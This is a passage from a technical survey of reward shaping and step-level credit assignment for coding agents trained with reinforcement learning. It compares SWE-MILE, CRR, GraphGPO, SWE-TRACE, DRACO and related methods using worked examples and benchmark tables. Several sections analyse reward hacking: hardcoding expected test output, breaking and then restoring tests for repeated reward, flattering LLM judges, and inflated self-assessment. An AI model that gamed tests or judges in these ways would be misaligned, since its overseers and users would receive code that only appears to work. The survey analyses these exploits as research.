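
Φ(tests) = p − 0.1 · [b > 0] − 0.5 · b

The bracket equals 1 if any pass-to-pass test fails and 0 otherwise. Without this fixed penalty, breaking one of 100 existing tests would lower the potential by only 0.005. The potential is 0 for the original code and 1 for a complete repair, and it can be negative if the agent breaks more than it fixes.

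The overall potential is 0.05 times the file potential plus 0.2 times the test potential, and the reward for a step is the change it causes. Suppose a task has one relevant file, 2 fail-to-pass tests and 100 pass-to-pass tests, and an attempt makes progress in four consecutive steps:

| Step | File potential | Test potential | Overall potential | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search lists the file | 0.2 | 0 | 0.010 | +0.010 |
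| The agent reads the file | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | +0.040 |
| An edit fixes one test and breaks four | 1 | 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.38 | 0.126 | +0.076 |
| An edit completes the fix | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | +0.124 |

The search made the later edits possible but earns only 0.01. SWE-MILE therefore passes some of each later change back to earlier steps. If rₜ is the change at step t, the credit is:

Cₜ = rₜ + 0.2 · (0.9 · rₜ₊₁ + 0.9² · rₜ₊₂ + 0.9³ · rₜ₊₃ + …)

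For the search, the backward credit is 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.81 × 0.076 + 0.729 × 0.124), or about 0.038, which brings its total to 0.048. The totals for the other three steps are 0.074, 0.098 and 0.124. Every earlier step gets backward credit whether or not it helped, so the last step of a needless detour just before a repair would get some. A badly formatted tool call carries an extra penalty of 0.25.

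### How much the credit changes an update

SWE-MILE adds this credit to the leave-one-out advantage (RLOO). In the previous section's group of eight attempts with three passes, a passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 2/7 = +0.714. If it contained the four steps above, those steps would have advantages between +0.762 and +0.838.

A failing attempt in the same group that takes the first three steps and then stops would have an advantage of −3/7 = −0.429. The credit would raise this to −0.399 for the search, −0.375 for reading the file and −0.353 for the edit. Training would still make all three steps less likely, though less strongly than without the credit. SWE-MILE samples 16 attempts per task, and if only one passes, each failing attempt has an advantage of just −0.067, so the edit would get +0.009. With these small weights, good steps in failing attempts get a positive advantage mainly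 on tasks that the model rarely solves.

SWE-MILE doesn't use the credit on tasks that the model never solves. Before computing advantages, it drops every group in which all attempts pass or all fail, even though the test potential could rank eight failing patches. It resamples difficult tasks once more in case a later attempt succeeds.

### Testing in a second sandbox

Running the tests after every edit could slow training a lot. *SWE-MILE* avoids most of the delay by giving each attempt a second copy of its environment. After each action, the harness compares the repository's fingerprint with the previous one and queues the action if they differ. The second environment repeats the queued actions in order and runs the tests after each one, while the agent keeps working in the first.

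In one training run, the agent changed the repository about four times per attempt. For each change, repeating the action took 1.8 seconds on average and running the tests took 7.3 seconds, adding about 36 seconds of work per attempt. Most of this work overlapped with the model's text generation, which took about 327 seconds, so the added delay was only 2.07 seconds per attempt. The extra tests run on processors that would otherwise be mostly idle while the GPUs generate text.

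This only works if repeating the same actions leads to the same state. Edits in a sealed container usually meet this condition, but browsing live websites would not.

### Results on repository issues

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 1,952 Python tasks from SWE-rebench V2. They compared SWE-MILE with their own versions of several other methods, all in the same harness. These included SWE-TRACE, which has a language model score attempts against a checklist for each task, and GiGPO and GraphGPO, which compare steps taken from matching states. The scores are averages over four attempts per problem.

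| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Turns | SWE-bench Pro | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 113.5 | 33.9% | 111.6 |
| G-RA | 57.9% | 107.4 | 34.1% | 114.1 |
| GiGPO | 58.4% | 93.5 | 34.7% | 91.2 |
| GraphGPO | 59.9% | 91.4 | 35.1% | 89.7 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 117.3 | 36.6% | 120.6 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% | 78.4 |

SWE-MILE beat GRPO by 5.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, and used about 30% fewer turns. GRPO made the agent's attempts longer than the starting model's. SWE-MILE mostly prevented this increase but didn't make the agent much quicker than the starting model.

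The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.8% | 39.3% |
| GRPO advantage instead of leave-one-out | 62.7% | 38.2% |
| Shell commands only, no separate tools | 62.2% | 38.6% |
| No file potential | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| No backward credit | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| No test potential | 60.7% | 35.8% |
| Neither potential | 59.4% | 34.7% |

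Without either potential, the model still beat GRPO by about a point. The potentials therefore account for 4.4 of the 5.6 points gained over GRPO on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 of the 5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. The test potential matters more than the file potential on both benchmarks.

The smaller differences may be partly luck. The researchers evaluated each model every five training steps and reported its best result, which tends to inflate scores, and a difference of one point on SWE-bench Verified is only five problems. The version without potentials also gives a different reward to attempts that pass the tests but run out of turns or context. It always gives them 0.6, while the full method gives them the fraction of their turns they had used when all the tests first passed. For example, if the agent finishes the repair at turn 50 and continues until turn 200, the full method gives a reward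 of 0.25. This discourages needless turns after a repair, so it may explain some of the difference in length.

Scores on both benchmarks rose and then fell as the researchers increased either weight, and fell more sharply when the weight on the test potential was too large. The researchers suggest that strong feedback on every step discourages exploration.

### Writing a whole repository

*SWE-MILE* also covers tasks in which the agent writes a complete package from a specification, usually starting from an empty repository. There are no relevant files to find, so the method uses only the tests, of which there may be thousands. A single test would hardly affect a percentage, so the potential is the number of additional tests that pass. The method caps the change at each step at 3 tests gained or 6 lost and multiplies it by 0.1, so a step can earn at most 0.3 or lose at most 0.6 before backward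 credit.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 3,675 such tasks. It scored 54.7 on the Doc2Repo benchmark, compared with 51.3 for GRPO, and 33.1 on NL2Repo-Bench, compared with 28.0. It also used 20% to 30% fewer turns.

Testing takes much longer here. Each attempt had about 27 test runs averaging 309 seconds each, so an attempt that lasted about half an hour needed well over two hours of testing. The researchers used four extra environments per attempt and combined consecutive edits to the same files, but the tests still finished by the end of the attempt in only 35% of cases. In the other cases, the remaining tests ran while other attempts in the batch continued.

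### Whether this prevents reward hacking

According to *SWE-MILE*, rewards based on potential differences "naturally prevent reward hacking". They do stop the agent from gaining reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing code. In the example task, breaking four existing tests reduces the reward by 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.02) = 0.024, and repairing them adds the same amount back. If the repair comes on the next step, the edit that broke the tests receives only about 0.004 in backward credit, so training still discourages it.

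The limits on each step's reward weaken this protection in whole-repository tasks. An edit that breaks 300 tests gets the same 0.6 penalty as one that breaks 6. If the agent then restores the tests three at a time, it earns 0.3 a hundred times. Training still wouldn't favour the breaking edit directly, because its backward credit can't exceed 0.54. But the total reward for restoring the tests would far exceed the penalty for breaking them, which couldn't happen with an unlimited potential difference.

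A larger problem is that the test potential has the same flaws as the tests. In the earlier example, the agent makes the prime-number script print the ten expected numbers. That edit passes the only test, so it earns the full 0.2 on top of the advantage of a passing attempt, more than any other step. In the pylint task, an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function would get nothing for that edit.

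The regression penalty also depends on which tests the script runs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that SWE-bench's validation leaves out test files that the pull request didn't modify, which makes agents look better than they are. A potential that used the same tests would miss the same regressions. SWE-rebench V2 reduces this problem by running each project's full suite. SWE-MILE's harness rejects and undoes edits to protected test files so the agent can't rewrite them, but this protection doesn't involve potentials.

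### Why the 1999 guarantee doesn't apply

SWE-MILE's reward has the form that Ng and colleagues described but doesn't meet the conditions of their proof, because the potential isn't 0 at the end of an attempt. A failed attempt that repairs one of two tests therefore keeps its 0.1. A passing attempt still always has a higher total than a failing one, but an approach that never passes can have a higher average than one that sometimes does. Suppose one approach passes 8% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, while another never passes but always repairs one of the two tests. Leaving out file and backward credit, their average totals are 0.08 × 1.2 = 0.096 and 0.1. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.2, the second approach would average more than any approach of the first kind that passed less than 25% of the time. This may be one reason why large weights did harm.

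SWE-MILE also credits each step mainly with its immediate effect. The theory judges an action by all the rewards that follow it, so a change that temporarily breaks the code would get full credit for the later recovery. If renaming a parameter breaks four tests and the agent updates the callers ten steps later, SWE-MILE deducts 0.024 from the renaming step and gives back less than 0.002 of that after the update. The agent can avoid the penalty by changing all the files in one edit, which the harness allows.

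However, meeting the conditions would remove most of the effect. If the final potential were 0 and each step got credit for every change in potential from that step onward, those changes would add up to −Φ(s), where s is the state before the step. This sum doesn't depend on the action, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged, though it could still make the updates less noisy, as a critic does. Any effect SWE-MILE has on the average update must therefore come from the departures that void the guarantee. The researchers say only that the 1999 paper inspired their method.

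### Credit for following the developers' route

The file potential is also biased, because its list of relevant files usually comes from the reference patch. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) points out that genuinely different patches can pass the same fail-to-pass tests. If the developers fixed a function and an agent correctly fixes the calling code in another file, the agent may never open the listed file and so miss up to 0.05 of direct credit.

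Because files keep their highest score, the file potential works like a one-time bonus. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that such bonuses prevent repeated collection but can still change which attempts training favors. The formula doesn't penalize opening irrelevant files, so an agent could get the full file credit by reading everything. The falling number of turns suggests this didn't happen on a large scale, and the low weight limits the damage. Still, the file potential added only 1.3 to 1.8 points in the ablations, and the researchers didn't check whether the trained agent had become less likely to try other solutions.

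### Scoring snapshots against other attempts

SWE-MILE treats all fail-to-pass tests as equally important, which its developers list as a limitation. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines testing during the attempt with a form of partial credit. It counts tests that pass and fail on the same patches as one test, and gives more weight to tests that fewer distinct patches pass.

CodeLift saves a snapshot of the agent's changes whenever the agent runs its own tests, since the agent is probably checking a candidate solution. The trainer later runs the hidden tests on these snapshots, which adds about 2.35 runs per attempt. It splits the attempt into segments wherever the results changed. Each step in a segment receives the score at the end of that segment minus the average final score of the other attempts. Unlike SWE-MILE, CodeLift bases a segment's credit on how good the code is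 at the end of the segment, regardless of how much the segment improved it.

In one NumPy task, the agent first made a repair that passed all eight tests, then rewrote the same code and broke five of them. The other attempts had an average score of 0.857. Scoring the whole attempt once would have given every step −0.524. Scoring snapshots gave +0.143 to the steps up to the repair and −0.524 only to the later ones.

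In another task, for the web library aiohttp, the agent added a correct version check but forgot to import a name it used, then added the import. The final patch passed all the tests, but the steps up to the missing import got −0.857, including the one that wrote the version check. SWE-MILE's formula would probably have deducted only about 0.02 for the same edit, so CodeLift penalizes temporary breakage much more heavily.

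Xu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified and the Python problems in SWE-bench Pro:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Weighted tests, final patch only | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| Weighted tests with snapshots | 38.3% | 20.2% |

The snapshots added 2.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.3 on SWE-bench Pro. When the researchers added snapshots to a different partial score, the gains were 1.1 points on Verified and 2.4 on Pro. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

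The larger gain is also hard to explain because the snapshots change the credit in so few segments. They affect only segments before the final one, and Xu and colleagues counted just 1,047 of these over 210 batches of 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, or about one per hundred attempts. The model trained without snapshots produced 5,741, so the agent may have learned from the snapshots early in training to avoid edits it would later have to repair.

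## Crediting steps by replay, comparison and judgement

Running the tests along the way can show that an edit fixed something, but not whether the agent would have found the bug without a particular search or whether a different edit would have worked better. To find out, a trainer can go back to a step and try another action, compare what several attempts did from the same state, or have a language model read the attempt and judge which steps helped.

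### Replaying an attempt from a chosen step

A step's credit is the model's average reward after taking the action minus its average reward before it. Counterfactual Rollout Replay (CRR), which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates something close to this by experiment.

The agent first makes an ordinary attempt. The trainer then picks a step t, restores the repository and the conversation to their state just before it, and has the model choose a different action. From there the model continues as usual until it submits a patch or reaches 50 turns, and the tests score the result. If R(τ) is the reward of the original attempt and R(τ′) the reward of the replayed one, the advantage of the original action is:

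Aₜ = R(τ) − R(τ′)

The trainer uses the replayed branch only for this comparison and trains on the original attempt. Steps without a replay keep the usual group advantage.

In the failing attempt from the earlier group of eight, the agent found the faulty function but later broke another feature. Suppose the trainer replays this attempt once from the diagnosis and once from the bad edit. In the first branch, the model searches somewhere else instead and still fails. In the second, it writes a different edit and passes.

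| Step | Original reward | Replayed reward | Advantage with replay | Group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Edit that breaks another feature | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.375 |
| All other steps | 0 | No replay | −0.375 | −0.375 |

The bad edit now gets more blame. The diagnosis no longer gets any, but it doesn't get positive credit either, because with pass-or-fail rewards a replayed step in a failing attempt can only get 0 or −1. A replayed step in a passing attempt can only get 0 or +1.

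Replaying from every step would take far too much compute, so CRR chooses at most four steps per attempt. It prefers steps where the model was uncertain, meaning that it spread its probability over many possible next tokens, and steps that are likely to change something. Reading a file has a type score of 0, a focused test run 0.25, a shell command 0.75 and an edit 1. If Hₜ is the model's average uncertainty over the tokens of its command, the selection score is:

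score(t) = Hₜ · (1 + 0.6 · type score)

At equal uncertainty, an edit therefore scores 1.6 times as much as reading a file. CRR skips steps where the model was nearly certain, because an alternative there would be an action the model almost never takes. It also can't fully correct a long mistake. In the passing attempt with a 25-step detour, at least 21 of the detour's steps would keep their undeserved +0.625.

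### What replay gained and what it cost

Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with CRR, three times each, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. They also tried a method that makes the same replays but trains on the replayed branch when it passes and the original attempt failed, instead of using the difference as credit.

| Training budget for each method | GRPO | Training on better branches | CRR |
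|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 attempts, not counting replays | 36.4% | Not tested | 41.7% |
| 321 H100-hours | 36.7% | Not tested | 41.7% |
| 48 H100-hours | 33.3% | 34.4% | 36.2% |

An H100-hour is one hour on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The first row makes CRR look better than it should, because CRR used 321 H100-hours and GRPO used 188. Replays took 133 of CRR's hours.

The second row is a fairer comparison because both methods ran for about 40 hours on the same eight GPUs. GRPO made 37,824 attempts in that time, but the extra 13,824 raised its score by only 0.3 points, so more compute alone would probably not have closed the gap. Better settings might have closed it, since Li and colleagues tuned CRR's parameters on 200 of the training tasks but ran GRPO with its framework's defaults.

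The third row tests whether the gain comes simply from replays producing more successful attempts to learn from. Training on the better branches gained 1.1 points over GRPO, while using the same kind of replays to assign credit gained 2.9. This 1.8-point difference is larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.7 points, so the credit probably accounts for much of the improvement.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few replays. One replay per attempt gained 2.2 points, four gained 5.3 and sixteen gained 5.6. About 12% of logged replays began with an invalid action, which makes them poor comparisons, but filtering them out made almost no difference.

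CRR's main weakness is the time it takes to restore and rerun a repository. Li and colleagues tested this with one training run per setting, in which they counted each replay as taking longer but kept total compute at 48 H100-hours. CRR scored 36.2% at the normal replay time, 34.8% at twice that time and 33.2% at four times, compared with 33.4% for GRPO. Its advantage therefore disappeared somewhere between a doubling and a quadrupling of replay time. Replays could easily slow down by more than that in a project that takes minutes to compile.

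### What the proof about replay leaves out

Li and colleagues prove that CRR's estimate is unbiased in a limited sense. For a given step, the average difference over many replays equals the expected reward after the original action minus the expected reward after the alternatives.

This holds only for a step fixed in advance. CRR chooses its steps after seeing the whole attempt, which gives extra weight to uncertain steps and edits. The proof therefore doesn't cover the training objective as a whole, and there is no guarantee that training converges.

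CRR also estimates a different quantity from the credit defined earlier. The average reward before a step covers every action the model might take, including the one it took, but CRR excludes that action from the alternatives. If the alternatives otherwise follow the model's usual probabilities and the original action had probability p, CRR's estimate is on average the true credit divided by 1 − p, or five times the true credit for an action with a probability of 80%. This average has the right sign but exaggerates the importance of likely actions.

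An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy, and CRR makes only one replay per chosen step. Suppose an action makes no difference and the model passes half the time either way. The original and replayed results will differ half the time, giving the step a credit of +1 or −1 when the correct value is 0. The standard deviation of this credit is 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a single reward minus a fixed baseline.

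Replay reduces the noise only if the branches tend to pass or fail together, for example because earlier steps have mostly decided the result. Li and colleagues found that the branches' results were correlated, increasingly so during training, and that CRR's advantages had about twice the signal-to-noise ratio of GRPO's. They acknowledge that neither finding proves that replay reduces noise in general.

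Finally, the proof assumes that the same commands always produce the same result. Removing flaky tasks helps, but a fault that affects only restored copies, such as a missing background process, would make the original action look better than it was, no matter how many replays were run.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

If two attempts reach the same state and then do different things, the trainer can compare them without replaying anything. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which finds states that occur more than once in a group of attempts and collects the actions the agent took from each. Every action gets the final reward of its attempt, discounted for each later step, and GiGPO subtracts the average for that state. It then combines the result with the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

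One of their examples comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one attempt, the agent clicks on the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks on the right one and buys it. In another, it moves on to the next page of results and never finds the item. Across the two attempts, the agent sees the first results page three times and clicks something different each time. With a discount of 0.9 per step (an invented value), the right click gets 0.9 because one more step follows it. The wrong click has three steps after it, so it gets 0.9³ = 0.73, and the click on the next page gets 0. Subtracting the average of 0.54 gives +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54.

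The wrong click still has a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, address this with GraphGPO, which combines all the attempts at a task into one graph. Each distinct state is a point in the graph and each action is an arrow from one state to the next. The distance d(s) is the smallest number of steps from state s to success along any arrows in the graph, even if no single attempt followed that route. If an action leads to state s′, its reward is:

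r = ω^(d(s′) + 1)

Here ω is a discount below 1, and the extra 1 counts the action itself. If a state has no path to success, GraphGPO sets its distance to the largest known distance plus one. It then compares the rewards of the actions that leave the same state. In the shop, success is one step away after the right click and three steps away after the wrong one. The next page has no path to success, so its distance is four.

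| Click on the results page | GiGPO | GraphGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right item | +0.36 | +0.12 |
| Wrong item, then back | +0.19 | −0.03 |
| Next page | −0.54 | −0.10 |

(These numbers use a discount of 0.9 for both methods and leave out the division by the standard deviation, so only the signs and order are comparable.)

GraphGPO can also give positive credit to a step in a failing attempt, which CRR can't do for the steps it replays. If the agent reaches a promising state and then makes a mistake, the step that led to that state can still get credit if another attempt succeeded from there. Cheng and colleagues found that early in training on ALFWorld, a simulated household, about 22% of the steps in failing attempts made progress towards the goal, while about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not.

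But distance is a crude measure. A state looks like a dead end if none of the sampled attempts happened to succeed from it. *MileGPO* (2026) also points out that GraphGPO can't distinguish states at the same distance from success, and adds credit for intermediate milestones.

### Why repositories rarely give two identical states

These methods were designed for environments where agents often return to the same page or room. Feng and colleagues reported gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld and 9% on WebShop, with almost no extra computing time. But a repository has far more possible states than these environments. If two agents fix the same line and one names a variable `end` while the other names it `stop`, their repositories are in different states.

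Defining a state is also a problem. If it includes everything the agent has read, two attempts no longer match after their first different command. If it includes only the files on disk, every step before the first edit starts from the same state. An agent that has just found the bug would then be in the same state as one that has read nothing, and GraphGPO would measure no progress in the search.

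When a state occurs only once, there is nothing to compare. GraphGPO sets the step's extra advantage to 0, and both methods use only the advantage for the whole attempt. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that identical states can be hard to detect in complex environments. In the SWE-MILE experiments, both methods beat GRPO by less than two points on SWE-bench Verified.

### Rubrics for each issue

A process reward model scores steps or partial attempts, usually by reading them. It doesn't need a matching state or a replay, so it can in principle score any step, including one that only reads a file.

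*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a rubric for each issue. The rubric lists weighted criteria, such as which files or functions the agent should find, what kind of change it should make, whether it works in a sensible order, and whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps. The checklists for finished web pages described earlier covered only the result, but these criteria also cover how the agent reached it.

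A reward model learns from pairs of attempts to score an attempt against its rubric. In some pairs, one attempt passes the tests and the other fails. In others, a language model prefers one attempt because its process was better. The reward combines the model's score s, which lies between 0 and 1, with the test result:

- Failing attempt: (1 − g) · s
- Passing attempt: g + (1 − g) · s

The constant g lies between 0.5 and 1. With g = 0.7, failing attempts get rewards between 0 and 0.3 and passing ones between 0.7 and 1, so a good process can't make up for failed tests.

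During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only finished attempts, and every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, although the paper's abstract describes "dense, fine-grained heuristic feedback on intermediate steps". If a failing attempt gets a higher score because it contains a correct diagnosis, this reduces the penalty for all its steps, including the edit that caused the failure. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with this reward solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.1% when trained with tests alone, and used about 10% fewer tokens.

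SWE-TRACE scores single steps when the trained agent is in use. The agent proposes several actions, the reward model scores each one, and the harness runs only the one with the highest score. This raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running several complete attempts in parallel gave 69.9% and needed about three times as many executions in the environment. The step scores therefore help to choose the next action, but they may not make a good training reward. SWE-RM's two early verifiers were equally good at choosing patches but performed very differently when used for training.

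### Moving an attempt's advantage between its steps

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives different steps different advantages in training. A judge, GPT-5.4 in the main experiments, writes criteria from the task and the group's attempts. For each attempt, it marks every criterion as passed, failed or not applicable and names the steps responsible. A step's quality Q is the share of passed criteria among those that mention it. Steps that no criterion mentions get the average Q of the mentioned steps.

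DRACO keeps the attempt's total advantage but divides it unequally. In an attempt with a positive advantage, a step's weight w is Q, so good steps get more of the credit. In an attempt with a negative advantage, the weight is 1 − Q, so bad steps get more of the blame. If the attempt's advantage is A, its steps contain N tokens in total, and step j contains nⱼ tokens, each token in that step gets:

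aⱼ = A · N · wⱼ / (nⱼ · sum of all weights)

Dividing by nⱼ keeps a long step from getting more credit than a short one of the same quality. The table applies the rule to two simplified attempts from the group of eight, each with four steps of equal length. The quality values are invented.

| Step | Attempt | Quality | Group advantage | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | Passes | 1 | +0.625 | +0.94 |
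| Needless detour | Passes | 0 | +0.625 | 0 |
| Edit that repairs the bug | Passes | 1 | +0.625 | +0.94 |
| Test run, not mentioned | Passes | 0.67 | +0.625 | +0.625 |
| Correct diagnosis | Fails | 1 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Edit that breaks another feature | Fails | 0 | −0.375 | −0.75 |
| Two test runs, not mentioned | Fails | 0.5 | −0.375 each | −0.375 each |

These advantages come from tests to keep the example consistent, but DRACO uses no tests in training. Its reward for an attempt is the number of criteria the attempt passes minus the number it fails, all divided by the number that apply.

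Gandhi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. They did not test DRACO on repairing repositories. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Training reward | Standard tasks | Harder tasks with unfamiliar apps |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.4% | 49.7% |
| Unit tests | 80.0% | 59.9% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% |
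| Fixed rubric, with step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% |
| Rubric for each task | 82.1% | 59.3% |
| Rubric for each task, with step credit | 85.3% | 61.5% |
| The same, with the model as its own judge | 81.1% | 61.0% |

When each task had its own rubric, step credit added 3.2 points on the standard tasks and 2.2 on the harder ones. With a fixed rubric, it added 0.8 points on the standard tasks and lost 1.1 on the harder ones. A plausible reason is that general criteria are hard to connect to particular steps. The judge's quality also mattered, since most of the advantage over unit tests on the standard tasks disappeared when the model judged itself.

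### Deleting steps to find out whether they mattered

A judge's opinion that a step was needless is sometimes easy to check. In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a successful attempt, delete one step along with any later steps that become impossible without it, and run the rest again. If the attempt still succeeds, they label the deleted steps redundant; otherwise, they label the step necessary. They train a smaller model on these labels, give necessary steps a bonus and reduce the reward of attempts with many redundant steps.

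In the coding example, the trainer could delete the edits to the configuration loader and the command that undid them. The tests would still pass, so these steps would no longer earn full credit.

But deletion works only for steps that change the environment. Deleting a file read doesn't change the repository, so the remaining edits would work just as well, even if the agent needed the information to write them. Wen and colleagues therefore label all information-gathering steps as necessary. This matters little in ALFWorld and WebShop, the two environments they tested, because most actions there change something. A coding agent spends much of its time searching and reading, so the method would miss many of its wasted steps.

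If an attempt fails when rerun without a step, that doesn't prove the step was necessary. Wen and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom for no reason, and walks back. Deleting only the walk back makes the attempt fail, although both walks were pointless.

### Credit for recovering from a mistake

An agent may correctly explain why a test failed and then continue with the same wrong approach. *RIPPLE* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents to act on their own diagnoses by separately judging three parts of a recovery: when the agent stops to reflect, what it diagnoses, and what it does next.

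Given only the attempt so far, a teacher model marks the point where the agent could have noticed the problem and writes a reference diagnosis. The agent's reflection is valid if it occurs close to that point. Its diagnosis must agree with the reference and cite evidence the agent has already seen. The trainer then runs the tests on snapshots of the code from before and after the corrective action. The action is valid only if the test results improve and a judging model attributes the improvement to the diagnosis.

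A valid part keeps the attempt's advantage only if it is positive, and an invalid part keeps it only if it is negative. Otherwise, the part gets 0. In the group of eight, a good diagnosis would get +0.625 in a passing attempt and 0 in a failing one, while a bad diagnosis would get 0 in a passing attempt and −0.375 in a failing one.

RIPPLE raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score by 6.5 points on SWE-bench Pro, 4.8 on the multilingual version of SWE-bench and 1.3 on SWE-bench Verified, where the confidence interval includes zero. The small gain on Verified makes sense, because only 17.8% of the base model's attempts there contained a mistake it could have recovered from, compared with 43.6% on Pro. These gains are relative to the base model, so they also include the effects of supervised training and ordinary outcome rewards.

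### How an agent could exploit a step judge

A judge makes step credit available almost anywhere, but gives the agent something new to exploit. Under group comparison, a habit that has no effect on success appears equally often in passing and failing attempts, so its average advantage is zero. But under DRACO or RIPPLE, if the judge always approves of a habit, such as writing a confident diagnosis before every edit, the habit gets credit in passing attempts and no blame in failing ones.

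With three passes in eight attempts, RIPPLE's rule would give such a diagnosis an average advantage of 3/8 × 0.625 = +0.23, even if it never helped. Training would therefore make it more common. This is the intended effect if the judge is right, but a judge that scores text highly for sounding good would have the same effect. RIPPLE's corrective actions are harder to fake because the test results must improve.

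SWE-TRACE keeps passing attempts above failing ones, but this only protects groups that contain both. When all attempts have the same test result, a tiny difference in the judge's scores can have as much influence as a real success, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts fail, and the rubric scores are 0.52 for one and 0.50 for the others. With g = 0.7, the rewards are 0.156 and 0.150. After the division, the first attempt gets about +2.65 and the others −0.38, the same as if it alone had passed the tests.

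DRACO's reward has a different weakness, because it counts only the criteria that apply. An attempt that passes nine criteria and fails one scores 0.8. An attempt that does so little that only two criteria apply scores 1 if it passes both. An agent could learn to avoid situations where it might fail a criterion.

The risk is most obvious when the agent scores itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, have a model assess its own progress before each action, adding 0.1 to the reward if the assessment is positive and subtracting 0.1 if it is negative. A model that always assessed itself positively could earn 5 points over 50 actions, while completing the task typically earns 1. They recognise that the added reward can bias the agent away from the real task, so they introduce it only after 40 training steps and phase it out between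 steps 70 and 80. On ALFWorld, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 96.9% of tasks with this schedule, compared with 91.4% when it assessed its progress but received no reward for it. This suggests that an exploitable reward can help when used temporarily, at least in a short training run.

### Compute, inside information and bad tests

| Method | Extra compute | Information the agent doesn't have | Effect of a bad test |
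|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (CRR) | Up to four partial attempts for each attempt | Hidden test results | Can enlarge the error at replayed steps |
| Matching states (GiGPO, GraphGPO) | Almost none | Hidden test results | GraphGPO can spread the error to other attempts |
| Judge plus tests (SWE-TRACE, RIPPLE) | Model calls, plus snapshot tests for RIPPLE | Hidden tests, and a rubric or reference diagnosis | The judge can soften the error or add its own |
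| Judge alone (DRACO) | Calls to a strong model for each task and attempt | None required | No effect, but a bad judge misleads training in the same way |

Replay is only as reliable as the final tests. Suppose an agent passes by making the prime-number script print the ten expected numbers, while the replayed branch attempts a real repair and fails. CRR would give the trick an advantage of +1, more than the +0.75 it got from comparison within a group of four. Li and colleagues recommend strengthening the tests and checking attempts with a model such as SWE-RM.

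In GraphGPO, one false success shortens the distance for every state that leads to it, so steps in other attempts can get undeserved credit too. This may rarely matter in repositories, where few attempts share a state.

A judge given the issue could detect that the script prints fixed numbers. But judges often use information that favours the developers' solution. SWE-TRACE's rubric generator is given the tests, and its rubrics name the files and functions the agent should change, so they can have the same bias as SWE-MILE's file potential.

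*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to SWE-TRACE, uses inside information even more directly to credit the steps of search agents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the model calculates how likely it would be to give the known correct answer. The step's basic credit is the change in a score based on this probability. Over an attempt, these changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, so extra searches can't raise the total by themselves. This works well when a question has one short answer. In code, the equivalent would be the probability of the reference patch, which would penalise correct patches that look different, as SWE-RL's similarity score did.

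### Why the scores do not form a ranking

CRR reached 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-TRACE reached 63.5%, but they used different models, training tasks and harnesses, so the gap doesn't show that SWE-TRACE assigns credit better. Tests by three teams, using SWE-TRACE or their own version of it, show how much these differences matter.

| Experiment | Model size | Tests alone | With SWE-TRACE | Gain |
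|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 4 billion | 36.2% | 38.9% | 2.7 |
| Han and colleagues | 30 billion | 61.1% | 63.5% | 2.4 |
| Li and colleagues | 14 billion | 36.4% | 39.1% | 2.7 |
| SWE-MILE | 9 billion | 58.2% | 60.5% | 2.3 |

The final scores range from 38.9% to 63.5%, and the 9-billion-parameter model beats the 14-billion one by more than 20 points. But the gains over training on tests alone are all between 2.3 and 2.7 points. Gains within one experiment are therefore much more informative than final scores, though they also depend on how carefully each team tuned its comparison methods.

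Li and colleagues compared CRR and SWE-TRACE using the same model and harness. CRR scored 2.6 points higher but used 321 H100-hours, compared with 233 for SWE-TRACE. Combining the two raised the score to 44.9%, so replay and the rubric seem to provide partly different information.

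## How agents learn to satisfy the tests without doing the task

More precise credit for individual steps doesn't help when an agent passes the tests with a trick. Training can unintentionally teach such tricks, and models differ widely in how often they use them.

### Three ways to game a test suite

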